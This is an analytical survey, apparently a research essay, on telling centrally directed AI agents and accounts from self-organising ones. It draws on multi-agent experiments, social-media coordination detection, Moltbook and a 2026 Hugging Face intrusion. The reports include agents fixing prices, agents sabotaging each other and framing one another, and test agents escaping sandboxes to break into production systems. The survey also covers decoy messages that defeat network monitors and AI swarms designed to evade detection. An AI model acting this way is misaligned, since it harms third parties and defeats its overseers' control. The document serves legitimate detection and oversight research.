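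Which conditions showed synergy depended on the analysis. Riedl normally sorted guesses into two classes, high and low. With three classes and the strictest comparison, only the groups whose agents were told to think about the other members showed synergy on the pair test. With three classes and a simpler correction for trends over time, only the other two conditions did. Riedl gives more weight to the strict comparison because it removes what agents would do without coordinating. That is reasonable, since agents with steady habits can score as synergistic. But an observer with one unfamiliar group and no agreed way to analyse it can learn little from a result that reverses with the choice of correction.

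A third measure, how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error, separated the conditions more clearly. It was close to zero with plain instructions and with personas, and clearly positive when agents had to think about the others. In those groups, the best pair of agents predicted the error almost as well as all three. Riedl attributes this to each agent adjusting to the shared feedback rather than to a particular partner. The agents also kept to different roles more consistently, with some habitually guessing high and others low. Three other models gave broadly similar results, while a much smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed at the game.

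These measures describe how agents' behaviour fits together, but nobody has shown that they can identify a controller. An orchestrator that responded to "too low" by telling three of the ten agents to add one would also produce stable roles and complementary guesses. The experimenter also supplied some of the plan by suggesting, in the third set of instructions, that other agents might be guessing higher or lower and telling each agent to adapt to them.

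### Copies that look commanded

In Riedl's game the agents' similarity was an obstacle they had to overcome. In other settings it can make them look centrally directed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

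An outsider could easily mistake eighteen identical names for the result of an order. Anthropic attributes them to the agents' similarity, since agents with the same model, surrounding software and context tend to do the same thing even when they have a huge range of options. In a more alarming case, agents were managing job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. An outsider could mistake this for a deliberate attack by a single operator.

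Anthropic also compared swarms with and without a nominal leader. Each swarm had 10 to 80 agents, a shared forum and code repository, and 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. Some swarms were told only to form teams, and others were also given a list of the kinds of team to form. In the rest, one agent was named "CEO" and the others were told to take assignments from it. The differences in instructions had little effect on the games, which were bad in all three cases.

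Swarms with and without a CEO may still behave differently. When every game is bad, quality reveals little about how the agents organised themselves, and naming a CEO does not ensure that the others obey. The study did not test whether an observer could tell the conditions apart. It also averages its published measures of coordination, such as the share of proposed code changes that the swarm accepted, over the three sets of instructions, so they cannot show whether coordination differed between them.

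The swarms behaved very differently depending on the version of Claude. Swarms of two older versions, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed many conflicting changes that the agents then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high acceptance rate. An observer who sees agents keeping to separate files might therefore infer a dispatcher when the cause is a newer model.

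### A baseline of isolated copies

To judge whether similar behaviour needs an explanation, an observer has to know how similar the agents would be with no contact and no controller. One can estimate this by running copies of the same model separately on the same task and counting how often they coincide. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, did this with 16 language models and about 300 people. They asked open questions such as "name a city" or "name a colour". Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others aimed to match, or to differ from, an unseen partner. The table shows how often two separate answers agreed:

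| | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

At these rates, matching answers are much weaker evidence of central control among copies of a model than among people. Suppose two agents give the same answer to ten unrelated questions, and a controller would have made them agree every time. If the agents were people with a 14 per cent chance of agreeing on each question, the ten matches would favour a controller by about 350 million to 1. For copies of an average model, with a 58 per cent chance, the ratio is about 230 to 1. For copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, it is only 2.3 to 1, because they agreed 92 per cent of the time with no reason to match.

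The same reasoning applies to the branch names. If 60 per cent of isolated copies would choose "mvp-game-loop", then 18 out of 30 is the expected number. If only 10 per cent would choose it, the chance of at least 18 doing so is less than one in ten billion, and the observer should look for contact, an order or some other shared influence.

The baseline also has to reproduce the agents' aims. When the goal was to match a partner, the models chose answers that another model was likely to choose. The number 1 made up about 6 per cent of their answers when they only had to name a positive number, but 79 per cent when they had to match. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the idea to study how models converge without communicating. Models that converge in this way are coordinating, but without messages or a controller.

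Ballestero and colleagues' figures show that copies of a model are bad at avoiding one another's choices, so a clean division of work among copies needs more explanation than two copies picking the same task. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each pair collided 27 per cent of the time, about 12 pairs would pick the same task. Even at the 11 per cent rate of the best model in the study, about five would. When ten copies take ten different tasks, something has probably made them choose differently, such as a dispatcher, messages or different instructions. In Carlini's compiler project, lock files did this.

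Even an irrelevant detail in the input can produce such a difference. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested groups of four agents, each a separate call to a model with no contact with the others. Each agent had to decide whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. In one arrangement, the agents' inputs differed only in a label numbering them from 1 to 4. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, agent 1 took part in 92 per cent of groups, agent 2 in 2 per cent, agent 3 in all of them and agent 4 in 34 per cent. An outsider watching several groups might well conclude that someone had assigned the roles.

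Giving all four calls the same long random identifier had the opposite effect. Groups of GPT-6 Sol were unanimous 91 per cent of the time and groups of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 88 per cent, compared with the 19 and 22 per cent expected if the calls had chosen independently. The models behaved as though they read the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Without an identifier, groups of GPT-6 Sol were unanimous only 39 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected, so sharing a model and a prompt was not enough to cause the agreement in that model.

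Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the effect, but 61 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's groups with the shared identifier were still unanimous. Isolated copies are therefore a fair baseline only if they receive the same inputs as the real group, including serial numbers and time stamps. An operator can get these inputs from the logs, but an outside observer seldom knows them.

### Testing for contact

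Anthropic's pricing experiment shows how hard it can be to isolate agents that work in a shared environment. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

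The agents could still respond to each other's prices through the board, so removing the messages did not end contact between them. Their similarity may also have contributed, because copies with equal costs could arrive at the same price without looking at the board. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by hiding the board, or by posting a false price for one seller to see whether the others follow.

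Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested groups of four agents whose instructions did not mention other agents. Two agents in each group held halves of one calculation. For example, one might have to find the digit sum of 861298 and multiply it by a number that only the other could work out. All four could save notes in a workspace that appeared to be their own but was shared by the group.

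With the shared workspace, both agents in the pair submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. In a second version, built independently by another researcher, they did so in 47 of 50. When the researchers gave each agent a private workspace and changed nothing else, the number fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. This is strong evidence of contact between the agents, because neither had the other's number and similarity alone could not have supplied it.

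Nobody had planned the coordination, and it depended largely on an ordinary sentence in the instructions that told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each other's notes in all 50 runs with that sentence, and in only one run without it. They needed the second check because the workspace was empty when they first looked.

Similarity can also make a log show more contact than the agents intended. In one run, the two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a result under the name "eighth_term", and the second overwrote the first. When the first agent checked its note, it found 77 where it had written 52. It judged 77 to be wrong and submitted 52. The log recorded one agent reading another's work, but this happened only because the two copies had chosen the same name.

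### Whether errors reveal the architecture

Teams with different architectures also make different numbers of mistakes, which an outsider may be able to count. Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator catches errors by cross-checking its workers' reasoning before combining their results. Rounds of debate provide a similar check in teams of equals, but agents that work separately have none.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes Kim and colleagues' estimates that independent agents multiply errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. It offers a simple model of the difference, in which workers make mistakes independently and the team fails if any mistake survives. If an orchestrator catches a fraction *d* of the mistakes, and mistakes are rare, the team fails about 1 − *d* times as often as it would without one. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3.9, which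 corresponds to an orchestrator that catches about 74 per cent of mistakes. The model is only a rough guide, because its factor for independent agents cannot exceed the number of agents, so it could not produce 17.2 in a team of ten.

Even a large difference in errors is weak evidence of central control on its own. In this model, independent agents that each made a quarter as many mistakes would fail about as often as the team with an orchestrator. An observer would have to know how often the individual agents make mistakes, which again requires a baseline of isolated copies. A low error rate also suggests only that the work is being checked, which either an orchestrator or a group of equals could do.

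The effect of adding agents also varies with the model. Kim and colleagues report that teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents and worse with more, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. Hybrid teams, which combine an orchestrator with contact between workers, needed 515 per cent more communication than a single agent, compared with 285 per cent more for orchestrated teams, but the two did not differ significantly in performance. An observer who can count messages might therefore identify a hybrid team by its extra traffic, which the results alone would not reveal.

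A team's findings may be more informative than its success rate. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. Anthropic compared them with agents that worked separately on parts of the code chosen in advance. Mythos Preview found 266 flaws as a swarm and 21 in the separate runs, but the swarm used about four times as much text and could search more widely. For flaws in the core code alone, the cost per flaw was similar. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

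The swarm's members chose where to look, and some specialised in particular kinds of flaw, while the separate agents stayed in the places Anthropic had assigned. An observer might therefore be able to recognise a fixed allocation from the agents' coverage, particularly if easy targets just outside the boundaries remain untouched. Coverage would be less useful for detecting an orchestrator that moved agents to wherever they were finding the most flaws, since a swarm that shares its discoveries could produce the same pattern.

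### Recovering who communicates with whom

Several recent studies try to reconstruct a team's network from what its agents write. *CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that looks for pairs of agents whose outputs are unusually similar in meaning and uses the order of the outputs to decide who informed whom. The teams averaged between three and seven agents and worked on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The method's average score was 0.87 and its best was 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every real link ranks above every absent one. GPT-5, asked to infer the links directly, scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

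Most of the method's success depends on correcting for similarities that don't come from contact between agents. Wu and colleagues train one part of their program to capture what all the outputs have in common, such as wording that comes from the same model and task, and another part to represent what is left. Without this step, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, so an observer who only linked agents with similar outputs would have done little better than guessing.

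The correction may remove evidence of a controller, because it estimates the common part from the team itself and not from isolated copies. If an orchestrator gave all its workers the same instruction, the effects of that instruction would appear in every output, and the program might discard them along with the effects of the shared model. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

The scores also rest on favourable assumptions. The observer must have each agent's output, not just the team's final answer, and know the order in which the agents finished. Messages can flow only one way, without loops, which excludes debates and the cycle in which Kim and colleagues' orchestrator repeatedly sends out work and collects results. The best scores came from teams that averaged 3.07 agents and 3.14 links. Three agents can have at most three one-way links without a loop, so nearly every possible link was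 present. These scores are therefore little evidence of how well the method would rule out links in a larger, sparser team.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) proposes a measure of influence for conversations, where participants can influence each other. It adapts conditional transfer entropy to text. A language model estimates how probable a participant's next post is, first with another participant's recent posts visible and then with those posts masked. As with animals, the measure can account only for recorded influences, so it cannot correct for a private instruction that several agents received before the conversation began.

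Recovering the network of links between agents would not show who controls the group. A star-shaped network, with one agent linked to all the others, might have an orchestrator in the middle or an editor that collects finished work. The direction of the links helps, but a message to every worker could contain an order, a question or news. To tell these apart, an observer has to read the messages or see what happens when they stop.

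Operators can also disguise the network. In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) added decoy messages between agents that would not normally communicate, choosing messages that had little effect on the recipients. They tested chains, trees and stars, and assumed that the observer had every message but didn't know who sent or received it. The decoys reduced the score of Wu and colleagues' method, tuned for its best possible result, from over 0.87 to 0.62. This score combines the share of proposed links that are real with the share of real links found. For GPT-5.4, it fell from over 0.62 to below 0.38. The teams' final answers stayed nearly the same, so someone who saw only those answers would probably not have noticed the change.

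Agents sometimes leave misleading evidence without an operator's help. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions, each to rewrite the same program in a different language, and did not tell them about each other. The agents began to sabotage one another's work, and some disguised their malicious code as another agent's, so an observer who trusted the record's labels would have blamed the wrong agent.

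## Studies of accounts and agents on public platforms

On a social-media platform, outsiders can see which account posted what and when, but usually not who runs the account or what instructions that person gave. Researchers have long used these public records to look for organised campaigns. Since January 2026 they have also studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, trying to separate what the agents do by themselves from what their owners tell them to do.

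### How coordination detection works

Many early tools judged accounts one at a time and looked for signs of automation. They can miss a campaign in which each account looks ordinary, or in which paid staff type the posts. Keller, Schoch and colleagues instead compared accounts with each other, looking for ones that posted the same text at the same time. Their study, *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2020), examined a secret government campaign during South Korea's 2012 presidential election. "Astroturfing" means passing off a centrally directed campaign as a grassroots movement. The researchers had a list of the campaign's accounts from court proceedings, so they could compare those accounts with ordinary users.

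In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general procedure for finding coordinated accounts. The analyst first guesses what traces a campaign would leave, such as the same link, the same image or posts in the same minute. The analyst then records which accounts left which traces, giving less weight to common ones, since many unrelated accounts may mention the same celebrity. Next, the analyst compares every pair of accounts, links those whose traces are unusually similar, drops the weak links and looks for clusters among the rest. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person then inspect each cluster.

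A shared trace is stronger evidence of coordination when accounts rarely share it by accident. In one case study, the trace was a Twitter handle, a public name that one account can give up and another can take. Twenty-three accounts took the same handle within five days in March 2017. Six others passed seven handles among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be seeking donations from both sides. Such exchanges are hard to explain unless the accounts had a common owner or their owners were in contact.

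Shared links are weaker evidence, because accounts can choose the same links without any contact. Suppose that 10,000 accounts each share 20 of the day's 1,000 news links, chosen at random. Only about one pair of accounts in 40,000 will have five or more links in common, but there are about 50 million pairs, so about 1,200 of them will do so by chance. If two accounts support the same party and both choose at random from the 100 links that its supporters like, they will have five or more in common 36 per cent of the time.

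Analysts therefore often add a time limit. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind one tool that does this: many accounts may share a link, but they are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time unless they coordinate. In a case study of propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, Pacheco's group linked accounts that retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

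Researchers can still detect real campaigns from simple traces. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found that coordinated accounts at the start of the war relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting, despite worries that campaigns were becoming more sophisticated.

### A directed campaign or an enthusiastic crowd

Activists who agree on a hashtag in a group chat are coordinated but authentic, while one person with a single fake account is inauthentic but not coordinated. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) makes this distinction and reports that researchers have been much better at detecting coordination than at telling whether it is authentic. Users who think alike can also look coordinated even if they have agreed on nothing. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (Axelrod et al., 2025) calls separating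 these users from coordinated ones an open question. A very strict similarity threshold would exclude most of them, but critics object that it also misses coordinated accounts.

Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary users can change whether they appear coordinated. An earlier study had reported deliberate interaction among the influence operations of thirteen states. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with data on 26 operations and on ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. When they looked only at the operations' accounts, some states seemed to work together, such as Qatar with Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. But this could easily have arisen without coordination (p = 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies), and none of their 197 tests was significant. The states might still have agreed on themes in private,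 which these tests might not detect.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, showed how much depends on what the analyst means by chance. They used the same 26 operations and seven types of action, such as reposting a post or using a hashtag. For each pair of accounts that had acted on the same item, they measured the time between the two actions and compared it with randomly reassigned times. If *p* is the probability of a gap at least that short by chance, the pair's score is

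score = −ln *p* − 1,

which averages zero for independent accounts. The researchers repeated the analysis with four models of chance. The table shows how often the score was high enough for a practical method to detect a coordinated group, according to their theory. Each of the 199 cases covers one operation and either one type of action or all seven together.

| Times that the model treats as equally possible by chance | Cases easy to detect |
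|---|---|
| Any time during which accounts were performing that type of action | 84% |
| Any time in the account's own active period | 81% |
| The account's usual hours on the same day | 54% |
| The times at which all accounts acted on the item | 36% |

The third model allows for one common cause, people being awake at the same hours, and the fourth allows for another, a post going viral. No model allows for both. The fourth may also be too strict, because the data included only a sample of ordinary users and many items had just two accounts acting on them, leaving almost nothing to compare.

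The theory also shows why small campaigns are hard to find. Among *n* accounts, a practical method can detect a fairly small group of *k* if the average score of its pairs exceeds about

√*n* / (*k* − 1).

With 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs an average score of about 1, which corresponds to a typical *p* of 0.13. A group of ten needs an average score of about 11, or a typical *p* of about 1 in 180,000. The calculation assumes that the scores of different pairs are independent, but Iannucci and colleagues accept that this is not true of pairs that share an account.

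A cluster can be significantly denser than chance without containing many of an operation's accounts. When the model of chance used each account's usual hours, the theory predicted that the signal would be too weak to detect in 51 cases. One of the search methods still found a cluster significantly denser than chance in 47 of them, but only 15 of those clusters contained significantly more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would. When the researchers combined all seven types of action, only 4 to 22 per cent of the accounts selected by their best method belonged to the operation in a typical case, depending on the model of chance. The rest were ordinary users.

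### What counts as a known campaign

The ground truth in both studies came from Twitter, which had suspended the accounts and attributed them to states. A method that finds these accounts therefore agrees with the platform's earlier judgement, but might miss campaigns that the platform also missed. The method of Iannucci and colleagues outperformed twenty earlier ones, but it worked best with the cruder models of chance, which count any shared daily rhythm as suspicious. This led them to suspect that the operations in the data were not trying to hide, and that better hidden ones were never included. The comparison with ordinary users was also uneven, because the data included at most 100 posts from each on the dates in question.

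The South Korean court list is better in this respect because it did not depend on a platform's detection software. But a list of members does not show how they made decisions. An office might have sent every account its text each morning, or a few staff might have written posts that the rest copied when they saw them. Either method would produce clusters of identical posts. Coordination detection therefore mainly answers the first of the three earlier questions, whether the members are coordinated. It does not establish where the decisions arose or who set the plan.

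### Campaigns that vary their behaviour

All of these methods rely on accounts being too similar. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI agents could remove much of that similarity. The article, which *Science* published as a policy forum in January 2026, describes "swarms" of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal and adapt to the reactions they get. Each agent can write its own text and act on its own schedule, which defeats searches for copied posts and synchronised activity.

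The article also suggests that such swarms would make central command harder to distinguish from self-organisation. An operator could let thousands of agents adapt locally and synchronise with a central node only occasionally, so investigators could find long periods with no commands to trace. Telling the two apart is harder still because genuine grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, which attackers could train their agents to imitate. Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to monitor for unusual coordination, mainly to make attacks more expensive.

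The argument is convincing for copied text and fixed schedules, but larger swarms may be easier to detect. In the theory of Iannucci and colleagues, the average score needed to detect a large group of *k* accounts among *n* falls with the square of the group's size, as √2·*n*/*k*². A swarm of 1,000 among 10,000 accounts could in principle be detected at an average score of only 0.014. In practice, detecting so small a difference would require a more accurate model of chance than the current one, under which ordinary users averaged as much as 0.28 in some cases even after accounting for their usual hours.

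AI agents also do not automatically vary their behaviour. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a network with 10 campaign agents promoting a political candidate and 40 ordinary users. In one version the campaign agents knew only their goal, and in another they also knew who their teammates were. In the third they proposed strategies every five rounds, and a separate orchestrator combined the proposals into a ranked list of five. The agents were not told to avoid detection. As they received more information about each other, their posts became more alike and their resharing more synchronised, which would have made them easier to detect.

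Just knowing who their teammates were made the agents coordinate almost as strongly as the deliberations and the orchestrator did, so an observer who measured only the strength of coordination could hardly have told the two versions apart. The researchers ran each version three times, so small differences between them might not have shown up.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They place AI-supported campaigns on four levels. At the first level, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, they direct a set of invented personas. Agents at the third level adapt their messages and targets with less supervision, and those at the fourth also revise their intermediate goals. The researchers warn against treating coordination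 as evidence of autonomy, since a second-level campaign can be highly coordinated while people make the important decisions.

It predicts that the first campaigns will be mixed, with real people choosing and passing on messages that an AI system has drafted. Checks for fake accounts would not expose such a campaign, because the accounts are real. The campaign could look like a grassroots movement to an outsider, even though one organisation supplied the material.

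### Moltbook and its owners

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post. Many run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run their own agent. Within days of its opening in late January 2026, agents announced a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and published manifestos against humanity. Many commentators took this as a sign that AI agents were organising themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta bought the platform in March.

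Every agent on Moltbook had an owner who could tell it what to post. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and the news site 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone post as any agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts both findings and asks which posts the agents made without human prompting. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), by contrast, states that there were no human users in the interaction loop.

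Li's method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat". At set intervals, the program wakes an agent, which looks at the platform, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. Moltbook's instructions to agents set the interval at four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner can prompt it at any moment. To measure regularity, Li uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean:

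CV = σ / mean gap.

Suppose one agent's gaps are 3.8, 4.1, 4.0 and 4.1 hours. The mean is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.12 hours, and the CV is 0.03. Another agent's gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.5 and 6.3 hours also have a mean of 4 hours, but their standard deviation is about 3.8 hours and their CV is 0.94.

The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Li used only the times of posts, because agents may comment in reaction to others, and classified the 9,838 agents with at least five posts:

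| CV | Li's category | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 16.9% |

Li counts the first two groups, about 15 per cent, as autonomous and the last two, about 55 per cent, as influenced by humans. The agent with erratic gaps in the example would fall into the mixed group because its CV is just under 1.

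### How far the gaps can be trusted

An agent can post irregularly without any human help. Suppose it checks in exactly every four hours and posts with probability *q* each time. The CV of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *q*). If it posts at half of its check-ins, the CV is 0.71 and it counts as mixed. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous.

Switching off the owner's computer can have a larger effect. An agent that posts every hour from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., then stops because the computer is off, has eight gaps of one hour and one of sixteen hours each day. Its CV is 1.77, so it would count as human-influenced even if its owner never sent it a message. The agents classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time would post only six times. Many of them may therefore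 have been running on a different timer from the one the method assumes.

Li compared the timing categories with promotional language and with the Twitter profiles of the agents' owners, and found no significant association with either. Li concludes that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement. This is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements, but the lack of association also means that these signals do not confirm the timing measure. In 118 posts, the same text offered to trade votes, and all of them came from accounts with very irregular timing. Such repetition looks more like a script than like people prompting their agents one post at a time.

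The main test was therefore an outage that began on 31 January, when Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and ended on 3 February. Li says it lasted 44 hours, though the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The platform had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the agents with irregular timing were the ones with active human operators.

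The outage may have produced some of this result. For example, an agent that posts every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after, has eighteen gaps of four hours and one of 68 hours, which gives a CV of 1.94. As Li describes it, the calculation excludes gaps of under a second but does not adjust for the outage. Agents that had posted before the outage and returned quickly could therefore count as irregular because of the outage alone, unlike agents that joined later.

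The paper also contradicts itself about who returned first. In another passage, regular agents resume before the human operators because they need no manual reconfiguration, and the regular agents' share rises from 9.2 per cent just before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart. Li finished the study in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain. Even without these problems, the outage would mainly show which owners noticed it and reconnected their agents, not whether those owners dictated every post or only restarted the timer.

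### Who started the famous posts

Li also traced six widely noticed themes to the first agent that posted about each. None of these agents was classified as autonomous. Irregular accounts started the posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency, and a mixed account started the anti-human manifestos. The other two agents could not be classified from their timing. The themes also became less common after the restart, with anti-human content falling from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts.

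This is weaker evidence of human authorship than it appears. Only 15 per cent of classified agents counted as autonomous, so four agents chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. The decline after the restart could mean that people had stopped promoting these themes, or that the themes had gone out of fashion. The wording of some posts may be better evidence. For example, the founding announcement of Crustafarianism offered 63 remaining "Prophet seats", which Li regards as typical of a human joke. But that is a judgement about style, and a language model could probably have written the same line.

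The evidence of common control is stronger for four accounts that produced 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Of their comments with usable times, 99.8 per cent appeared on a single day, 5 February. Their comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for copied text would have missed them. This supports the policy forum's warning about varied text, though the operator apparently did not try to vary the timing.

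*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers an overlapping period and lists the four highest-scoring posts on Moltbook. Three came from accounts in Li's group of four, and two of those three posts had titles about awakening. One operator may therefore have been responsible for much of what looked like a popular movement among agents. The scores are also doubtful, because another agent had published working code for casting many votes at once.

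Zhang and colleagues also looked for coordination across the whole platform and found that 13.7 per cent of agents had similar names, were active at the same times or posted duplicate text. They took this as a sign that one owner was running several agents. In the largest case, 136 agent names posted the same instruction for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. These instructions presumably have to follow a fixed format, so separate owners could post identical copies. Copies of one model can also produce the same names or words without contact, as the experiments with language-model agents showed.

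### Fast replies and little conversation

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the first twelve days, about five times as many comments as Li had. They found little sign that the agents formed a community. Nearly all comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents did not seem to return to particular partners. Li similarly found that only about 1 per cent of links from a commenter to another agent ran in both directions.

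These findings weaken the case for self-organisation, which requires members to respond to each other. Thousands of agents that read the same instructions and post into the same feed can produce recognisable themes while influencing each other very little. The agents did reply to posts, but a reply rarely led to an exchange in which they could have adjusted to one another.

Agents can reply quickly to new posts without a dispatcher alerting them, so fast replies could mislead an observer looking for central control. According to Brach and colleagues, a post typically received its first comment after 34 seconds. If 10,000 agents each check the platform once every four hours at random times, one of them checks it about every 1.4 seconds. Even if only one in twenty of those visits led to a comment on a given new post, the first would arrive in about half a minute on average.

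### Activity in business hours

Zhang and colleagues found that posting peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Agents do not sleep, so the researchers inferred that most of them were running interactively, with their owners present, rather than as fully autonomous background programs. Brach and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, but they cite Zhang's group for the finding, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

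The peak does show that people's schedules affected the platform, but not that most agents depended on them. Suppose 70 per cent of posts come from programs that run evenly round the clock, and the other 30 per cent come from people working within the same ten hours. The platform will then be about twice as busy in those ten hours as at other times, even though most posts have no connection with anyone's working day.

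A separate daily profile for each agent would avoid this problem. If an agent posted only within the same few hours every day, that would be evidence against it running unattended around the clock. But the profile would look much the same whether a person prompted the agent during those hours or started a script each day and left it running.

### What regular timing reveals about an agent's aims

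Even a perfect measure of regularity would show only what triggered a post. A timer can trigger a post whose purpose a person chose, and a person can trigger one whose subject the agent chose:

| | A person chose the aim | The agent chose the aim |
|---|---|---|
| **A timer triggered the post** | An agent advertises its owner's token every four hours | An agent wakes every four hours and picks its own subject |
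| **A person triggered the post** | An owner dictates a manifesto | An owner types "post something" and the agent decides what |

Regular gaps point to the top row but do not distinguish between its two cells, and irregular gaps do not distinguish between the two cells in the bottom row either. Li acknowledges that owners can schedule promotional posts and that a careful operator could imitate the heartbeat. One account, FiverrClawOfficial, posted 6,705 comments, most commonly three seconds apart. This timing is good evidence of a script but no evidence that the agent decided for itself to flood the platform.

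The aim may also have come from a third party, the platform's designers. The instruction file that Moltbook gave to agents suggested that they share something they had "helped your human with today". This wording may be the source of phrases such as "my human", which appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the outage and which many readers thought the agents had developed themselves. An agent could follow the suggestion on schedule, without instructions from its owner, and still be carrying out the designers' idea.

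Separating these cases requires the agent's instructions and a record of what its owner told it before each post. Li had neither, and names the lack of posts with a known origin as a limitation. Researchers could obtain such posts by running their own agents on such a platform, prompting some by hand and leaving others alone. They could then measure how often the timing method misclassifies posts, although the agents left alone would still be working from instructions written by a person.

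## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, seen from outside and from inside

Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion later obtained the agents' instructions and a record of their reasoning, which the Moltbook studies lacked. Hugging Face first studied the attack from the traces left on its machines. The attackers turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and outside researchers then read their messages and reasoning.

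OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of test software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data hidden inside, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. Some got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets there and downloaded four private code repositories.

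### One attacker, as seen from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected its own agents with the attack. Hugging Face used a language model to help analyse more than 17,000 logged events. It attributed the campaign to an "autonomous agent framework" that carried out many thousands of actions through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It did not know which model the framework used, but said it could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available model without safeguards.

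Much of this was right, since AI models were making the decisions and working at machine speed. But Hugging Face also wrote of "the attacker's agents", implying that they belonged to someone who wanted to break in. This was a reasonable guess, because people are behind most intrusions and a tool that a criminal had started and left to run could have produced the same log. In fact, the agents came from a developer's own test with some safeguards switched off, which was not among the possibilities the company listed.

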